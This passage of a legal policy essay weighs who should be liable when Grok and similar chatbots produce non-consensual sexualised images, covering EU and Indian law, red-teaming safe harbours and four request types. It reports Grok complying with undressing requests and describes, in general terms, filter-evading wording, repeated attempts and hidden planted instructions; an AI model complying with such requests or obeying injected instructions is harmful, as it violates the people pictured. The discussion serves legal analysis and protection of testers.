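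A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the directive's introduction, includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration, or the predictable behaviour of children. A company could argue that these examples concern carelessness and immaturity, and that deliberately using a chatbot to undress a stranger in an image is very different. The claimant could answer that a chatbot that breaches the AI Act's ban lacks the safety the law requires.

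The directive is clearer about damage caused by both a defect and a third person's act. The company must compensate the victim in full, but may then try to recover money from that person under national law. The directive's introduction gives the example of somebody exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity, which is close to a jailbreak. The Texan and Californian rules on dividing damages can leave the victim to bear the share of a user who can't pay, whereas the EU rule puts that risk on the company.

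A company also can't avoid liability by proving that a defect appeared after release if the defect came from an update under its control. That rule would have been relevant to Grok's July 2025 posts, which xAI traced to a faulty update.

For most people in Grok's pictures, however, the directive will be of little use, because it covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and physical injury
- medically recognised harm to mental health
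- damage to property, with some exceptions
- loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes

The directive does not compensate people for privacy infringements alone. A woman who develops diagnosed depression after Grok generates an image of her undressed may have a claim, but humiliation and anger alone would not give her one. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation either, so Campact would have recovered nothing under it for the false statement about its funding. Victims can still sue under other laws, such as data protection law. A company might also argue that a picture is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product, though a claimant would argue that the defect is in the software that made the picture.

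### India's warning to X

India threatened to remove X's existing legal protection rather than impose a new duty. On January 2, 2026, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent X a formal notice about obscene images made with Grok. According to Lacsina, the notice gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. It warned that X could lose its safe harbour under section 79 of the Information Technology Act.

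India's Section 79 protects an online service from liability for other people's information, as Section 230 does in America, but with more conditions. The service must exercise due diligence, follow the government's rules, and remove unlawful content once it has proper notice. Unlike in America, a service can therefore lose this protection for poor moderation.

X told the government it would follow Indian law, and reportedly blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. Deleting accounts deals with users without changing the tool. The threat seems to have worked faster than the European investigations, although X was under pressure from several countries that week and changed Grok for all of them.

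In February, India amended its rules to require services that offer AI image tools to use reasonable technical measures against unlawful output, including non-consensual intimate images. A company that fails to do so risks losing its safe harbour.

If X lost the protection, a prosecutor or a victim would still have to prove an offence or a civil wrong, and X could then argue that the user was to blame. It is also doubtful that section 79 ever protected Grok's pictures, because Grok edits photographs and posts the results. The section covers third-party information, and a service can lose the protection by selecting or modifying what it transmits.

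## How should responsibility be divided?

The user and the operator should usually share responsibility, because each can prevent abuse in ways that the other can't. It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when a user gets past an operator's good precautions.

People disagree about the right rule partly because they want different things from it. Those who mainly want to punish malice look for whoever intended the harm, while those who mainly want to compensate the person in the picture look for whoever can pay. In an essay summarised by The Regulatory Review, the law professors Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones argue that lawmakers should decide which values they want to promote before regulating what AI produces.

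### The user alone

The case for holding only the user responsible rests on intent. The user chooses the victim and decides to humiliate her, while the company's staff may not even know she exists. Even critics of xAI accept that the user is to blame. Scott Shapiro, who teaches law and philosophy at Yale, told The Politic that the user's liability was the easy part and that "the question is whether the company can be" held liable too.

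Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) suggest in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that it may make more sense to hold users liable the more elaborate their prompting is. They imagine someone who finds an elaborate jailbreak, gives the model a script of abusive dialogue and connects it to social media to bully vulnerable people. But they add that a victim could still accuse the company of negligence if reasonable precautions would have prevented the manipulation.

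British criminal law takes a similar approach to models that offenders adapt to make CSAM. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the new offence covers people who optimise models for this purpose, but not developers whose models they misuse. Other countries may be less lenient towards developers. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn that providing a general model can expose developers, and even researchers, to criminal risk for what users make with it.

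Economists and lawyers often ask instead who could have prevented the harm with the least effort or expense. They call this party the least-cost avoider and would make it liable. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation LawAI, suggests that this may be the user when the misuse is intentional. That seems right at first, since leaving a stranger's photograph alone takes no effort.

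But liability only deters people who expect to pay. Suppose a picture does $100,000 worth of harm, the user has $5,000, and one user in fifty is identified and sued successfully. The expected cost is then $100, however much the court awards. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky argue in *Deepfake Liability* (2026) that people who make deepfakes are very hard to identify and usually have too little money to be worth suing. X can probably identify a paying subscriber more easily than an anonymous user, but the subscriber may still have too little money to be worth suing.

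Prison can deter a user who has no money, but *Mapping AI Policy* points out that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity. The police depend on the operator for the prompts, pictures and account details, and a rule that held only users responsible would give the operator little financial reason to keep good records or to help.

### The operator alone

The best argument for making the operator pay is that one change to its software can stop thousands of users from abusing it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues add that companies profit from these tools, without which the problem would be much smaller. They want victims to be able to claim the company's profits from the abuse as well as compensation, which could help when a court has difficulty setting damages for humiliation.

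Just Security goes further and treats the ability to make unlawful pictures with trivial prompts as a wrong in itself, separate from what any user does with it. A lawsuit quoted by Techdirt alleges that a man used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexualised images of his stepdaughter, and that he chose it because it was less restrictive than other models. If that is true, it supports the idea that weak guardrails attract abusers. Better guardrails might have stopped him, or they might have sent him to a model he could download and run himself.

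Under the proposal in *Deepfake Liability*, a company could avoid liability by preventing the easy, anonymous and untraceable creation of explicit deepfakes of identifiable people. This is milder than a true operator-only rule, which would make the company pay however good its safeguards were. Under that rule, victims wouldn't have to prove what a reasonable filter looks like, and the company could spread the cost across all its customers.

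Under such a rule, even malicious users would pay nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, notes that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little. This objection applies to both simple rules, because each exempts either the operator or the user from liability.

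Heavy liability could also suppress lawful speech. Henderson and colleagues worry that companies would build chatbots that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all, which could hide true information about a sexual predator. They reject strict liability because they think it could shut down a promising industry.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, are less worried. The law gives human speakers extra protection because fear of being sued might silence them, and a program has no such fear. But the company that runs the program does fear being sued, and it can make the program refuse to answer. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse someone who knowingly defames a public figure just because an audience wanted to hear the false claim. This is a good reason not to give companies special protection, but it doesn't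 show how many useful answers would be lost.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that product liability may not cover political deepfakes, because American law strongly protects political speech. Too little liability can also discourage speech. Mary Anne Franks told The Politic that women may hesitate to post photographs, or to appear online at all, if anyone can turn their pictures into fake pornography.

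### Each for its own act

Ayres and Balkin would judge the user and the company separately. A user who writes a prompt to defame somebody and publishes the result is liable because of that intent. The company has to take reasonable care in designing, testing and updating its system. This includes preparing for foreseeable misuse, and a warning to users doesn't excuse a careless design.

They judge the company by how much care it took because AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a rule based on the program's intent might leave no one responsible. They also argue that replacing a human with software shouldn't lower the duty of care. If X employed illustrators to fulfil public requests, for example, it would have to tell them not to draw strangers undressed.

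Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, disagree about intent. They point to experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. These factors could matter for an agent that plans a fraud by itself, but they matter less for a chatbot that edits a picture on request, because the user's intent is usually obvious. Neither proposal would make the AI system a legal person.

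If both the user and the operator are liable, the law also needs a rule for when one of them can't pay. Suppose a court awards a woman $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the user, who has no money, and 40% to the operator. If each owes only its own share, she gets $40,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the operator, which can then try to recover $60,000 from the user.

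Jurors may make the problem worse by blaming the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), about a third of the mock jurors blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario. A program can't pay damages, so its share of the blame has to go to someone else. In 73% of the answers that blamed the AI, the user, the victim or both then received a larger share. Some increase is unavoidable when one party drops out, but in 27% the increase was more than proportional.

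The study therefore recommends joint and several liability for negligent users and the companies that deploy AI. It concedes that this could burden small companies and wouldn't help when the blame moves to the victim alone, as it did in 24% of those answers. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests joint and several liability specifically for CSAM, because that material is harmful in any context.

The main weakness of sharing responsibility is that courts have to decide what counted as reasonable care in each case. That takes time and expert witnesses, and a company can't know in advance whether its precautions will be good enough.

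### The operator, unless it met a tested standard

A published standard would make the company's duty more predictable. It could also remove a bad incentive that Henderson and colleagues identify. If liability depends on what a company knew, the company may prefer not to find out what its model can produce. A company that keeps correcting its model also creates evidence that it knew about the problem.

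They would instead hold a company liable for false statements only if it hadn't used standard practices for reducing the risk. Companies that followed best practices, which could include fixing persistent errors after a complaint, would get a safe harbour. They were writing about defamation, but the same approach could work for pictures.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a broader safe harbour that would protect developers from all tort claims over users' misuse if they take part in a scheme of private oversight. It also considers a weaker version, in which courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Neither version would block claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws, so a state could still sue a company for advertising safeguards that didn't work.

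The weaker version seems better, because a company can meet a standard and still have an unsafe product. For example, a Senate bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* would give legal protection to companies that follow guidelines on removing CSAM from training data. Cleaning the data is worthwhile but may not be enough. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles described preliminary results in which her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. With a picture editor, the user also supplies a photograph, so the model doesn't have to generate the child from scratch.

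A good standard would have to test what the finished product does. No common standard exists yet, and the main safety benchmarks leave out NSII. Testers would need to try plain requests, disguised requests and repeated attempts, and test again after each update. They would also need freedom to attack the product in ways its maker hadn't expected.

### Protecting the testers

A ban on circumvention can also catch people who get past a guardrail to report it. An abuser and a tester may type the same words but differ in whether the person pictured consented and in what they do with the result. The xAI terms that Techdirt quotes from the company's suit against Terry Harwood forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and don't mention consent. Read literally, they would cover the Reuters reporters who tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another.

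In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. To stop companies from favouring friendly testers, universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or suspended researchers could appeal through a transparent process. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

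Fear of reprisals can also affect what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues report that some may test text instead of pictures because pictures are more provocative. That may be one reason so little is known about how well image editors resist attack.

For CSAM, a company's promise isn't enough, because making the material can be a crime even in a test. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should create a narrow safe harbour for such tests. She repeated the call in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), after the Grok scandal. A partial precedent is the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main American hacking law, although the department could withdraw it at any time.

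Offenders might pose as testers to exploit a safe harbour. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors, but that would exclude the independent researchers whom Longpre and colleagues want to protect. Britain has compromised by letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. This prevents a company from excluding all of its critics, although a cautious minister might still exclude them.

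Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports changing the law but doubts that xAI wants a much safer model. The legal risk of testing is a poor excuse for the pictures of adults, because xAI could have tested for those with consenting volunteers, as Reuters did.

### Four requests under four rules

Suppose that an integrated chatbot publicly posts a sexualised picture of a real woman who hasn't consented. This could happen in four ways:

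- **Plain:** a user openly asks for the edit, and the chatbot complies.
- **Disguised:** a user gets the same picture with wording chosen to get past a filter.
- **Persistent:** a user succeeds after 200 attempts.
- **Planted:** a user innocently asks for a summary of a thread, and the chatbot obeys an instruction that somebody else has hidden in it.

The table shows who would have to compensate her under each rule.

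| Request | User alone | Operator alone | Each for its own act | Operator, unless it met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | User | Operator | Both, if the operator lacked an ordinary safeguard | Operator, since it would fail any serious test |
| Disguised | User | Operator | User, and the operator if a reasonable check would have caught the picture | Operator, unless it had passed tests with disguised requests |
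| Persistent | User | Operator | User, and the operator if it ignored the refusals | Operator, unless it limited repeated attempts as required |
| Planted | Whoever hid the instruction | Operator | Whoever hid it, and the operator if its precautions were poor | Operator, unless it had passed tests with hidden instructions |

The rules differ least on innocent users, who shouldn't be held responsible under any of them. A user-only rule reaches that result only if it considers intent rather than who tagged the chatbot. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), which is about copyright, explains that punishing innocent users would also be pointless, because punishment can't make them avoid something they can't control.

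The operator avoids responsibility for the plain request only under the user-only rule. That rule is hard to defend here, because the operator could have stopped the request with an ordinary filter and the user may have no money.

The persistent user is the most blameworthy of the four. Deepfake Watch reports that xAI makes this argument against Harwood, whom it accuses of a "calculated scheme to weaponize" Grok. But persistence also gives the operator more chances to act. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after ten refusals would cut that to about 10%. An operator that allows 200 attempts is therefore also at fault, however badly the user behaved.

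The sharpest disagreement is about disguised requests that get past good safeguards. In these cases the operator did nothing wrong, and the user may be unable to pay or impossible to find. The woman harmed would still be compensated under an operator-only rule, but she might get nothing under the other three rules, even though she did nothing wrong either. One compromise would exempt an operator that met the standard from fines and punitive damages but still require it to compensate her. A company the size of SpaceX could easily pay this, but a small developer might need insurance.
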